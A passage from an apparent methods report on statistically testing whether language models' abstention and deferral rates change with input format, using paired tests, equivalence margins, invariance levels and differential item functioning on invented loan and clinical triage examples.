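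Wilcox and colleagues then replaced the right answer with a wrong one, which made abstaining the only correct response. Abstention rose by 5 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for only two models. A format effect of 6 points, the largest that letters caused in the logic questions, would be small next to the gap between Terra and Astra but as large as the average effect this benchmark is designed to measure. It could also reverse the order of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, which abstained on 36.1% and 41.3% of the answerable questions.

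Astra's high abstention rate isn't necessarily a fault. Judging by the published scores, when the right answer was available, Astra was right about 34% of the time and wrong about 3%, while Terra was right about 52% of the time and wrong about 48%. Astra is the better choice when wrong answers would do serious harm. No expert checked the questions, so some abstentions may be reasonable responses to faulty questions.

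### Deferrals that the scoring hides

A test with no category for deferral will count deferrals as something else. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave three small open models 60 cases in which a patient describes symptoms. There were four levels of care:

- A: stay at home.
- B: see a doctor within a few weeks.
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.
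- D: go to the emergency room.

In one version of the test, the model replied with a letter. In the other, it replied in free text, and two larger models acting as judges converted each reply to a letter. The patient's message was the same in both. The table gives each version's accuracy and the number of free-text replies that both judges later classed as deferrals.

| Model | Letter | Free text | Deferrals in free text |
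|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% | 2 |

One of the deferrals concerned a patient with symptoms of high blood pressure. Gemma 3 12B recommended the emergency room for a reading above 180/120, a clinic visit by the next day for a reading of 140 to 180, and a visit within two weeks for anything lower. It then asked for the reading. When the researchers added a fifth label for replies that depend on information the patient has yet to provide, both judges moved this case and three others from B to the new label.

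Most of these deferrals had counted as correct answers, because B was acceptable in three of the four cases. The paper says that all four had counted as correct, but its accepted answers for the blood-pressure case were C and D. Adding the fifth label lowered Gemma 3 12B's free-text accuracy from 71.7% to 65.0% according to one judge and to 66.7% according to the other. Deferral therefore doesn't explain why this model did worse in free text. In most of the cases that produced the accuracy gaps, the two versions differed by one level of care.

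The four-letter scheme recorded a deferral rate of zero for Gemma 3 12B, although the model had deferred on 7% of the cases. A loan test that accepts only "approve" and "reject" would also miss deferrals. If the model hedged more often when the input was JSON than when it was prose, the test would record the hedged replies as approvals or rejections, and some would count as correct by luck.

Adding a label still leaves some cases unclear. A doctor who reviewed 16 of the replies considered three of the four deferrals appropriate. The doctor also classed one reply as a deferral, though both judges had read it as a recommendation to see a doctor within 48 hours.

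### Partial abstention and the judge's rule

The blood-pressure reply is a partial abstention because it gives usable advice but leaves the final choice open. "I can't tell" would be a full abstention. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* that some replies reject a question's premise and still give an answer. A single label under-counts these replies, so their judge records separately whether a reply abstains and whether it attempts an answer.

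Suppose a model replies to a loan application with "Approve if the income is confirmed, otherwise reject. Can you confirm it?" The table shows how different rules would probably classify this reply.

| Rule | Probable label |
|---|---|
| Approve or reject only | Approve or reject, as the judge guesses |
| One label that counts caveats and partial answers, as Kirichenko and colleagues use | Abstained |
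| Separate labels, as Lim and colleagues use | Abstained and attempted an answer |
| A deferral label for missing information, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues use | Deferred |

The rule for counting abstentions can create or conceal a format effect. If 100 prose records produced 10 full abstentions and 15 partial ones, and 100 JSON records produced 20 full and 5 partial, counting both kinds would give an abstention rate of 25% for each format. Counting only full abstentions would give 10% for prose and 20% for JSON.

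Technical failures can also look like abstentions. When Pagadala and colleagues supplied no passages, Qwen3.5 abstained in 2.0% of replies, gave no single answer in 3.4% and failed to finish properly in 11.0%. Counting all three as abstentions would give 16.4%. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which compares ways of measuring models' preferences, reports malformed output in 54.3% of replies from a model called Hermes. The refusal rate in that study also depended on how the researchers asked, and they warn against applying a rate from one type of question to another.

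Errors by the judge blur real differences too. The judge in *AbstentionBench* was right 88% of the time. If it had been wrong equally often about abstentions and answers, a true abstention rate of $r$ would have appeared as

$$0.88\,r + 0.12\,(1-r) = 0.12 + 0.76\,r.$$

True abstention rates of 5% and 15% would appear as about 16% and 23%, so a 10-point difference would shrink to 7.6 points. A judge that made more mistakes on replies to JSON prompts than on replies to prose prompts could also produce a difference where none existed.

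### Deferral on the same record in different formats

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that puts the same record into several formats, lets the model defer to a human, and compares the deferral rates. The closest is a comparison of table formats by Kim and colleagues, who proposed LTEM, an extension of Markdown. They asked five models the same questions about the same tables in six formats, ran each combination three times, and counted explicit refusals to answer separately from replies that their software couldn't use. The table shows five of the six formats.

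| Format | Refusals per 10,000 replies | Unusable replies per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 46 | 15 |
| LaTeX | 38 | 267 |
| HTML | 30 | 11 |
| CSV | 22 | 9 |
| LTEM | 15 | 14 |

Models refused about twice as often with Markdown as with CSV, roughly 300 times versus 140 out of about 65,000 replies per format. Neither format can show merged cells, so that limitation doesn't explain the difference. But Kim and colleagues tested only accuracy for statistical significance, and a single model or a few awkward tables could have produced most of the gap. The scoring rule also affects comparisons between formats. LaTeX had fewer refusals than Markdown, but would have five times Markdown's abstention rate if unusable replies counted as abstentions.

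For a lender with 10,000 applications a month, the difference between Markdown and CSV would amount to 24 files. The experiment can't show how large the difference would be if the prompt invited the model to defer. Every question had an answer, and the researchers kept only questions that two small models got right, which removed many of the cases where a model might abstain. The paper also doesn't describe giving the models an option to abstain.

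Fraile Navarro and colleagues counted deferrals for two styles of input, a structured clinical description and a message in the patient's own words. In free-text replies, Gemma 3 4B deferred on four of the 60 structured descriptions and none of the messages. Qwen3-8B deferred on none of the structured descriptions and two of the messages. These counts are too small to show an effect of style. If style had no effect, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight. The two styles also differ in more than layout, so they aren't equivalent versions of a record.

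In the file experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o declined to rank two patients from a text file but ranked them from a CSV file. Declining is similar to abstaining, but the model didn't pass the case to anyone, and we can't infer rates from a single case.

The near-invariance to letters doesn't fill the gap, because Ling and colleagues relabeled the answers and left the statements unchanged. Their more relevant result is that the models abstained more often on puzzles that took more steps to solve, with a correlation of 0.32. A format that makes a record harder to read would therefore probably raise deferral too. Their results don't show whether deferral differs between two formats that are equally easy to read.

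Repeating the abstained questions without the option to abstain would help interpret a direct test. A researcher could offer "approve", "reject" and "refer to a loan officer" in every format, then present the referred applications again with only the first two options. Suppose a model refers 20% of applications in prose and 35% in CSV. If it gets only half of the additional CSV cases right when it has to decide, it was guessing, and the referrals were justified. If it gets 90% of them right, the CSV layout made it refer applications it could have decided.

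## Testing whether the overall measurement changes between formats

Suppose a model defers on 150 of 500 loan applications written as prose and on 165 of the same 500 written as JSON. The gap of 3 percentage points could come from the format or from chance. To find out, a researcher runs the same records several times in each format and measures how often decisions change between identical runs before comparing the formats record by record.

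### Repeated runs and the noise floor

Setting a model's temperature to 0 doesn't remove all the noise. A server usually handles many requests at once, and the rounding in its arithmetic depends on which requests it processes together. A small rounding difference can change one token, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) measured how often a small Qwen model's answers to 3,380 test questions switched between right and wrong when the questions stayed the same. Restarting the software with identical settings switched 1.38% of answers, and sending the questions in a different order switched 1.72%. Rane then turned on, one at a time, seven features that speed up a server and in theory leave its answers unchanged. Each switched between 1.47% and 1.78% of answers. Three had a detectable effect compared with restarts, but none did compared with reordering.

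The noise floor should therefore include every source of variation that the comparison between formats includes. If a researcher tests the prose format on Monday and the JSON format on Tuesday, a floor based on two prose runs from Monday may be too low. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) reduces this problem by running all its repeats within one day and alternating between models.

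In *AutoOnboarder* (2026), an agent learns a form-filling job and then decides whether to submit each form or halt. Repeating only the evaluation produced 70 changes in behaviour at one budget and 77 at another. Repeating the learning as well produced 123, and the three resulting agents submitted 18, 37 and 2 of the 39 valid forms. A noise floor measured by repeating only the evaluation would therefore be too low for any comparison that also repeats the learning.

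The noise floor also differs between models. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 5.37% of outcomes changed between two runs of 14 models, but the rate was zero for Gemini 3.7 Flash and about 11% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The floor can also differ between versions of one model. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) restarted three versions of a decision model that differed in numerical precision. Of 2,400 decisions, the restart changed 0, 5 and 20, depending on the version.

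Two runs are too few to estimate a floor well. Rane's three restarts form three pairs, and the two runs in each pair differed on 25 to 62 questions. When Rane used the pair with the fewest differences as the floor, the test wrongly flagged the remaining run as a changed system. Rane recommends at least three runs.

Researchers who run an open model themselves can sometimes remove the noise between repeated runs. Rane's repeated runs all matched token for token when the software's rounding didn't depend on the batch. But when repeated runs never differ, any change to the text looks important. A borderline decision might flip after an extra line break just as it might after a switch to JSON.

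Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested minor changes to requests on 150 tasks in which a model had to call a software tool. Over ten identical runs, only one to four tasks per model changed outcome. They also compared four trivial variants of each request, including one that only collapsed the spacing. Their published figures imply that two variants led to different outcomes in about 0.3% to 4.4% of cases, compared with roughly 0.1% to 1.3% for two identical runs. A format study could therefore add a control with two JSON versions that differ only in spacing. If outcomes differ between prose and JSON no more often than between those two versions, the differences show general sensitivity to the text, not a special effect of JSON.

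### Comparing deferrals record by record

Here are the 500 invented applications in full, using one run per format.

| | Defers in JSON | Decides in JSON | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defers in prose | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Decides in prose | 55 | 295 | 350 |
| Total | 165 | 335 | 500 |

The deferral rates are 30% and 33%, but 95 decisions, or 19%, flip. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only those 95. If the format doesn't change the overall rate, a flipped record is as likely to be a deferral only in JSON as a deferral only in prose. With $b = 55$ of one kind and $c = 40$ of the other,

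$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{225}{95} = 2.37,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.12. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. (An exact calculation, which treats each flip as a coin toss, gives 0.15.)

A researcher who treated the two formats as separate samples of 500 would get a p-value of 0.31. That calculation allows for one sample happening to contain harder applications, which can't happen when both contain the same ones. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, estimate that ignoring the pairing typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 when researchers compare a model with a compressed copy. Here the factor is 1.5, because results differ between the two formats more often than they typically do between a model and its compressed copy. *Measuring Behavioural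 Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses McNemar-type tests to compare whether a model answers a questionnaire item or returns "NA" in Chinese and in English, which is close to measuring abstention.

Cochran's Q extends the test to $k$ formats. Let $C_j$ be the number of deferrals in format $j$, $R_i$ the number of formats in which the model defers on record $i$, and $T$ the total number of deferrals. Then

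$$Q = \frac{(k-1)\left(k\sum_j C_j^2 - T^2\right)}{kT - \sum_i R_i^2}.$$

For two formats, Cochran's Q equals McNemar's statistic. A large Q for prose, JSON, CSV and Markdown shows that at least one rate differs but not which one. The researcher then needs to run McNemar tests on pairs of formats and correct for multiple tests.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, used Cochran's Q on 23 models. Each model judged 14 ethical dilemmas in four phrasings, with 30 runs of each phrasing. They applied the test within each dilemma, matching runs across phrasings by run number. Runs with the same number are otherwise unrelated, so matching them gained nothing. In a format test, the matched units should be records.

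They also report the gap between the highest and lowest rates at which a model endorsed an action, which averaged 0.52. With 30 runs, a model that endorsed the action half the time under every phrasing would still show an average gap of about 0.19 by chance alone, just under their 0.2 cutoff for calling a model robust. A study that reports the range of deferral rates over four formats should also report the range over four runs of one format.

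#### Repeated runs and the paired bootstrap

Five runs per format on 500 applications give 2,500 pairs of decisions. If the proportions stayed the same, a McNemar test on all 2,500 pairs would give a p-value of 0.0006. This p-value is far too small, because five runs on one applicant carry much less information than one run on each of five applicants. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) warns of the same problem in its own McNemar tests, where each task supplies five pairs.

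The paired bootstrap avoids this. The researcher randomly draws 500 records from the original 500 with replacement, so some records repeat and others are left out. Each time a record is drawn, all its runs in every format are included. The researcher calculates the difference in deferral rates between formats, then repeats the procedure perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form a 95% interval. If several applications come from one borrower, the researcher should draw borrowers instead of individual applications, just as Rane drew whole exam subjects for one set of questions.

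The bootstrap fails when no decision flips, because every redrawn set also has zero flips. Blagojevich and Sunderland switch to an exact interval in that case. Zero flips in 2,400 decisions are still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.15%.

### Equivalence within a margin fixed in advance

The p-value of 0.12 doesn't show that the deferral rates are the same. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a non-significant result is an absence of evidence for a difference, not evidence that there is none. With 50 applications and the same proportions, the p-value would be 0.63, so if a non-significant result counted as invariance, researchers could most easily establish invariance by testing very few applications.

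In an equivalence test, the researcher instead assumes that the rates differ by at least some margin and looks for evidence against that assumption. The margin has to be based on how the measurement will be used. A lender with 10,000 applications a month might tolerate 500 more or fewer reviews than planned, which is a margin of 5 percentage points. The lender must choose this margin before seeing the results, since a margin of 10 points chosen afterwards could make the invented example pass.

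The usual procedure tests separately whether the difference is below +5 and above −5, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed when the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. The standard error for paired decisions is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{b+c}{N} - \left(\frac{b-c}{N}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.19 - 0.0009}{500}} = 0.0194.$$

The interval is 3.0 ± 1.645 × 1.94 points, or about −0.2 to 6.2. It includes zero, so the data don't establish a difference, but it also extends beyond 5, so they don't establish equivalence either. The lender needs more data.

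With 1,300 applications and the same proportions, the interval would end just below 5 and the formats would pass. McNemar's p-value would be about 0.013, so the difference would be statistically significant but small enough for the lender to accept.

### Flips beyond the noise floor

Overall rates can be equivalent even when many individual decisions change. Rane had the model store its working memory at lower precision. Accuracy changed by 0.13 points, with a 90% interval of −0.37 to 0.63, well inside a margin of 1 point. Yet 3.36% of outcomes flipped, about twice the noise floor. Compared with one of the reference runs, 63 answers became right and 61 became wrong (McNemar's test, p = 0.93). Blagojevich and Sunderland tested a compressed model on 31,275 questions. It got only six fewer right than the original, but 436 answers became worse.

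If repeated runs within each format differed on 12% of applications in the loan example, noise would account for 60 of the 95 flips. The other 35 flips, or 7 percentage points of the 19% flip rate, would be in excess of noise.

The excess has an exact meaning. Let $u_i$ be the chance that the model defers on record $i$ in prose and $v_i$ the chance that it defers in JSON. The chance of a flip between one prose run and one JSON run is

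$$u_i(1-v_i) + v_i(1-u_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[2u_i(1-u_i) + 2v_i(1-v_i)\bigr] + (u_i - v_i)^2.$$

The two terms in square brackets are the chances of a flip between two prose runs and between two JSON runs. Averaged over all records, this gives

$$\text{flip rate} = \text{mean of the two noise floors} + \text{mean of } (u_i - v_i)^2.$$

An excess of 7 points therefore means that the average squared change in the chance of deferral is 0.07. Different shares of applications could produce this average. The format could have switched 7% of them between never deferring and always deferring, or changed the chance of deferral by 50 points for 28% of them. A uniform shift of 3 points would contribute only 0.0009 to the 0.07, so most of the changes must have cancelled out in the overall rate.

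Each format needs its own floor because the formula uses the mean of the two. If repeated JSON runs differed on 26% of applications, that mean would be 19% and there would be no excess. The formula assumes that runs are independent for a given record, so a fault that spoiled one whole run would invalidate it.

The 7-point excess is also uncertain. Its 95% interval is roughly 2.5 to 11.5 points if the 19% and the 12% are treated as independent, though a bootstrap over records would give a better interval. Rane passes a change only if the upper bound on the excess is within a tolerance of 0.5 points. Even with 3,380 questions, the results were inconclusive for five of the seven features that should have had no effect. Showing that a format causes practically no extra flips can take far more records than showing that deferral rates are close.

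When comparing rates, extra runs help less than extra records because they remove noise within a record but not variation between records. With a noise floor of 12%, five runs per format on the 500 applications would narrow the 90% interval to about 0.8 to 5.2 points, which still fails. The correct p-value would be about 0.03, not 0.0006. Using the same number of prompts to run 2,500 applications once in each format would give an interval of 1.6 to 4.4 points, which passes. A lender could run most applications once and repeat a random subset to estimate the noise floor.

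### Levels of invariance in psychometrics

A model that deferred on a random 30% of applications in every format would pass the test of equal rates, although its deferrals would be useless. A stronger test compares how deferral depends on accuracy. Psychometricians have a graded set of definitions for a similar problem. They model a person's score on question $i$ as

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i,$$

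where $\xi$ is the trait, such as reading ability. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the score rises with the trait, the intercept $\alpha_i$ is the expected score when the trait is zero, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining variation. Each level in the table adds a requirement to those above it.

| Level | Must be equal between groups | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which trait | The structure of the test |
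| Metric | Loadings | How the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | Variance of the remaining variation | Spread of the observed scores |

In the paper-and-screen example, metric invariance fails if a question separates good readers from poor ones less sharply on a screen. Scalar invariance fails if the question is harder on a screen for everyone.

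In *Advances in Measurement Invariance and Mean Comparison of Latent Variables*, Jiang, Mai and Yuan (2017) credit Horn and McArdle with the term "scalar invariance" and Meredith with "strong" and "strict" invariance. Meredith's strong invariance combines the first three levels. Jiang, Mai and Yuan take the order of the tests from a review by Vandenberg and Lance, which found that scalar invariance rarely holds in practice. *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators*, a study of strain at work, lists the comparisons that the metric and scalar levels permit. *Comparing RMSEA-Based Indices for Assessing Measurement Invariance in Confirmatory Factor Models* notes that researchers test the strict level less often than the others.

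Researchers usually move up a level when a test finds no significant difference. Jiang and colleagues object that a violation missed at one level distorts the tests above it. They instead use equivalence tests at every level and state the largest violation they will tolerate.

### A deferral curve for each format

These definitions can be adapted to deferral by fitting one curve per format:

$$P(\text{defer}) = \mathrm{logistic}\bigl(a_f\,(t_f - p)\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{logistic}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

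Here $p$ is the accuracy for a group of records, such as applicants in one band of credit scores. The threshold $t_f$ is the accuracy at which the model defers half the time in format $f$, and the slope $a_f$ measures how sharply deferral falls as accuracy rises. This curve keeps predicted deferral rates between 0% and 100%, unlike the straight line that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted.

The correspondence with the psychometric model is clearest in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of deferring:

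$$\log\frac{P(\text{defer})}{1-P(\text{defer})} = a_f t_f - a_f\,p.$$

The loading is $-a_f$ and the intercept is $a_f t_f$. This adapts the original factor-analytic method, in which many questions measure one unobserved trait. Here there is one kind of response, and the researcher measures or supplies $p$. The table gives adapted versions of the four levels.

| Level | Requirement for prose and JSON | Comparison it permits |
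|---|---|---|
| Configural | Deferral falls with accuracy along a curve of this shape in both | Whether the model defers more on harder records |
| Metric | Equal slopes | How much a given change in accuracy alters the odds of deferral |
| Scalar | Equal slopes and thresholds | Deferral rates at the same accuracy |
| Strict | Also equal scatter of records around the curve | How well accuracy predicts deferral on single records |

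The strict level needs the largest change. A yes-or-no decision has no separate error variance, because the probability of deferral determines how much the decision varies. Formats can still differ in how much deferral rates vary among records with the same accuracy. For example, the model might defer about equally often on all of these records in one format, but always defer on some and never on others in another format.

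A lender that has a prose result for one model and a JSON result for another needs the scalar level to hold for both models. The invented curves below show what can go wrong without it. The last column assumes that half the records are at 60% accuracy and half at 90%.

| Format | Slope | Threshold | Deferral at 60% accuracy | Deferral at 90% accuracy | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 10 | 75% | 82% | 18% | 50% |
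| JSON | 10 | 80% | 88% | 27% | 58% |
| CSV | 4 | 75% | 65% | 35% | 50% |

Prose and JSON have the same slope, so moving from 60% to 90% accuracy divides the odds of deferral by the same factor in both. The only difference is that the model defers more often with JSON at any given accuracy. Prose and CSV have the same threshold and the same overall deferral rate, but with CSV the model keeps more of the cases it gets wrong and defers more of those it gets right. Comparing only overall rates or thresholds would miss this difference.

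To test a level, the researcher can resample records with the paired bootstrap, refit both curves to each sample, and check whether the 90% interval for the difference lies within an acceptable margin. For example, a lender might accept a difference of up to 3 points in the threshold and 20% in the slope.

### Which accuracy goes into the curve

The result also depends on where $p$ comes from. Suppose a model is right on 80% of a group of applications in prose and 70% in CSV. In both formats, it has a slope of 10 and defers half the time when it estimates its accuracy at 75%. In prose, it estimates its accuracy correctly and defers on 38% of the group. The table shows the CSV threshold a researcher would infer, depending on whether the model's estimate reflects its lower accuracy in CSV.

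| Model's estimate of its CSV accuracy | Deferral in CSV | Threshold using CSV accuracy | Threshold using prose accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (correct) | 62% | 75% | 85% |
| 80% (too high) | 38% | 65% | 75% |

Using the prose accuracy for both formats makes a justified rise in deferral look like extra caution, and it hides the model's failure to detect its errors. Accuracy measured within each format is therefore more useful to a lender. But the 65% in the bottom row comes from applying the same rule to a wrong estimate, not from a change in the model's rule.

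The accuracy-sentence protocol tests whether the rule itself changes between formats. If the model relies on the stated accuracy, a loss of accuracy on CSV no longer affects the comparison, so a shift in the threshold suggests that the rule changed. The result applies to models that receive such a sentence, and the lender's model may not receive one.

Measured accuracy also contains sampling error. With 50 records per group, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. Errors of this size flatten the fitted curve, so a format with fewer records or noisier decisions could appear to have a lower slope. The groups should therefore be large and contain the same records in every format.

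*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 thesis, treats 6,005 prompt configurations as groups and finds that the scores of five open models depend strongly on the prompt. A configuration can make a task harder and also make a model less capable, so separating these effects requires a special statistical model. Accuracy measured within each format combines them. It is enough to judge whether deferral follows accuracy, but not to determine why accuracy fell.

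### Loadings across input conditions, and the need for a trait

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested the configural and metric levels on language models that simulated survey respondents. Four models answered a 44-question personality inventory in the role of particular people, under seven conditions whose input ranged from the person's demographics to a full profile. The loadings in this study measure how strongly each question is connected to the others on the same trait.

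For three of the four models, the grouping of questions into five traits generally held across the input conditions. But no model's loadings matched the human respondents' in any condition, and more than half the questions differed significantly. In a further study with 702 people and a 60-question inventory, fewer than half differed. The differences were smaller between inputs with similar amounts of information and appeared mainly with the least informative inputs.

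These conditions changed the information the models had about a person, which a change from prose to JSON should not do. Zhang and Ma also set aside the scalar and strict levels, which are hard to satisfy because the models' answers varied less between people than human answers do. A study of deferral needs the scalar level to compare rates.

Sühr and colleagues raise a more basic objection to using human tests on language models, which is that a personality test assumes a trait the model may not have. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. A score near the human average is therefore weak evidence that a model has the trait. Human averages are often close to the middle of the scale, and a model that gives the same answer to every question can also score there, because some questions are reverse-scored.

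A deferral rate doesn't depend on any such trait, because it is a count of what a model did with a set of records. Likewise, $p$ is the share of the model's decisions that were right. The format test uses the method of checking invariance that Sühr and colleagues themselves recommend, but not the contents of a human test.

The objection applies again if a researcher calls $t_f$ the model's "caution" and expects it to carry over to other tasks. For example, GPT-5-nano's threshold in the escalation test didn't carry over to exam questions. An equal threshold in prose and JSON would show that the model treats the two formats alike on loan applications of the kind tested, but not that the same threshold applies to hotel bookings.

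## Testing which records behave differently: differential item functioning

An excess flip rate of 7 points, as in the loan example, shows that the format changes some decisions, but it doesn't identify the applications affected. A lender would want to know which they are, because the cause could be as simple as a second debt that the model overlooks in nested JSON. Educational testers look for exam questions with a similar problem by testing for differential item functioning (DIF). A question shows DIF if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maths question that demands advanced reading. Pupils who are still learning the language will do worse on it than native speakers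 who are equally good at maths.

Some evidence suggests that prompt changes affect some items much more than others. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave 13 small open models two personality questionnaires. They varied the persona the models adopted and details that should not matter, such as the symbols for the answer options. For a substantial share of the questions, those details accounted for more of the variation in answers than the persona did.

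### From exam questions to loan records

The table shows how the parts of an exam correspond to the parts of a deferral test.

| Exam | Deferral test |
|---|---|
| Person taking the exam | Model, or one run of a model |
| Question | Record |
| Group, such as first language | Input format |
| Right answer | Deferral |
| Ability | Overall tendency to defer, or accuracy |

Testers first match people on ability, because a group that is weaker overall will do worse on most questions, and that alone is not DIF. They often match on the rest score, which is a person's score on all the questions except the one being tested, so that the answer to that question doesn't affect the matching. For deferral, the rest score would be the number of other records on which a model defers.

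A format's effect on a record is uniform if it multiplies the odds of deferral by the same factor for every kind of model. It is non-uniform if the factor depends on the kind of model, for example if JSON lowers the odds for models that defer often and raises them for models that rarely defer.

A question can show DIF without being faulty. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF from the text of about 42,000 school test questions. Many of the words associated with DIF came from minor topics that the tests covered on purpose. Similarly, if a model defers more often on a loan record in JSON, the record may be harder to read in that format, in which case the extra deferrals are sensible.

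### One record in three bands

The best-known DIF test uses a formula that Mantel and Haenszel published in 1959 for medical statistics. Mapuranga, Dorans and Middleton (2008), in *A Review of Recent Developments in Differential Item Functioning*, note that many testing programmes had used essentially the same procedures since the late 1980s.

Suppose 15 models each judge one invented loan application ten times in JSON and ten times in prose. A researcher ranks the models by how often they defer on all the other records, averaged over both formats, and divides them into three bands of five. Each band has 50 runs of the application in each format.

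| Band | Deferrals in JSON | Deferrals in prose | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer often | 38 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 2.11 |
| Middle | 27 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 1.76 |
| Defer seldom | 12 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1.66 |

In the top band, the odds of deferral are 38 to 12 in JSON and 30 to 20 in prose, or 3.17 and 1.5, which gives a ratio of 2.11. To combine the bands, let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the deferrals and decisions in JSON in band $k$, $c_k$ and $d_k$ the deferrals and decisions in prose, and $n_k$ the total number of runs. The common odds ratio is

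$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_k a_k d_k / n_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k / n_k} = \frac{7.60 + 8.10 + 5.04}{3.60 + 4.60 + 3.04} = 1.85.$$

The testing industry converts this ratio to its delta scale:

$$\Delta = -2.35\,\ln\hat\alpha.$$

The sign of $\Delta$ depends only on which format is in the numerator of the ratio. Its size here is 1.44. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026) tested the usual cut-offs of 1 and 1.5 in simulations and kept them in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*. The last column below shows how each class would change a deferral rate of 50%.

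| Class | Size of delta | Odds ratio | New deferral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | below 1 | below 1.53 | below 60% |
| B, moderate | 1 to 1.5 | 1.53 to 1.89 | 60% to 65% |
| C, large | 1.5 or more | 1.89 or more | 65% or more |

Maeda and Lu set out the full rule, which adds significance tests. An effect counts as at least moderate only if it differs significantly from zero, and as large only if it is also significantly greater than 1. If all 300 runs are independent, the invented record has a standard error of 0.60 on the delta scale, so its 95% interval is about 0.26 to 2.62. The effect is significant and belongs in class B, but the data are compatible with anything from a negligible effect to a very large one.

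These classes are more useful for judging exam questions than for planning staffing, because the same odds ratio can mean different changes in the deferral rate. An odds ratio of 1.53 raises a deferral rate of 50% to 60%, but raises a rate of 5% only to about 7%. A lender should therefore also look at the change in percentage points.

### Regression and item-response versions

The common odds ratio can miss a non-uniform effect completely. Suppose the deferrals in the top, middle and bottom bands were 30, 25 and 20 in JSON and 40, 25 and 10 in prose. JSON lowers the odds of deferral in the top band and raises them in the bottom band, but the common odds ratio is exactly 1.

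Logistic regression can detect this pattern. Let $\theta$ be a model's tendency to defer, and let $F$ be 1 for JSON and 0 for prose. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{defer})}{1-P(\text{defer})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\theta + \beta_2 F + \beta_3\,\theta F.$$

If $\beta_3$ is zero, the effect is uniform and $\beta_2$ is the log odds ratio. If $\beta_3$ is not zero, the effect depends on the model's tendency to defer. For the original record, with the bands coded as −1, 0 and 1, $\beta_2$ is about 0.61, which again gives a delta of 1.44. $\beta_3$ is estimated at about 0.1 with a standard error of about 0.3, so there is no sign of a non-uniform effect.

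Researchers who use regression often classify an effect by how much the format terms increase $R^2$, a measure of how well the regression predicts the responses. For the invented record, the increase is about 0.022. This is negligible under both the cut-off of 0.13 that Zumbo and Thomas proposed in 1997 and the cut-off of 0.035 that Jodoin and Gierl proposed in 2001. Cichrová and colleagues propose cut-offs of 0.010 for moderate and 0.021 for large uniform effects, which would make the same effect barely large. In their simulations, the 2001 cut-offs classified 27% of items with uniform DIF correctly, and the new ones classified 63% correctly. A study that reports only the class could therefore find a format effect or dismiss it, depending on its cut-offs.

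The item-response version estimates each model's tendency together with the properties of each record, instead of calculating a rest score beforehand:

$$P(\text{defer}) = \mathrm{logistic}\bigl((a_i + a'_i F)(\theta - b_i - b'_i F)\bigr).$$

Here $b_i$ is the tendency at which a model defers on record $i$ half the time in prose, and $a_i$ is how sharply deferral on that record rises with the tendency. Switching to JSON changes $b_i$ by $b'_i$ and $a_i$ by $a'_i$. A uniform effect changes only $b_i$, and Cichrová and colleagues measure its size as $a_i\,|b'_i|$, with cut-offs of 0.426 and 0.638. These are the delta cut-offs divided by 2.35, so the invented record, at 0.61, again shows a moderate effect. The item-response version needs much more data because it estimates several values for every record and one for every model.

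### Repeated runs and paired formats

Ordinary DIF tests assume that each person belongs to one group and takes the test once. The invented test violates both assumptions, because each model takes it in both formats, ten times in each.

The models deferred 77 times in JSON and 58 times in prose. The Mantel-Haenszel test uses only the totals for each band, so its p-value is 0.024 however the 19 extra deferrals are distributed among the models within each band. A single model in each band could supply all of that band's extra deferrals (8, 7 and 4), while the other twelve defer equally often in both formats. Or 14 of the 15 models could each defer once or twice more in JSON.

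If the format had no effect, each model's difference would be equally likely to go in either direction. Three models would all change in the same direction about one time in four, and fourteen would about one time in 8,000. The p-value of 0.024 is therefore far too small if three models cause the difference, and far too large if nearly all of them contribute.

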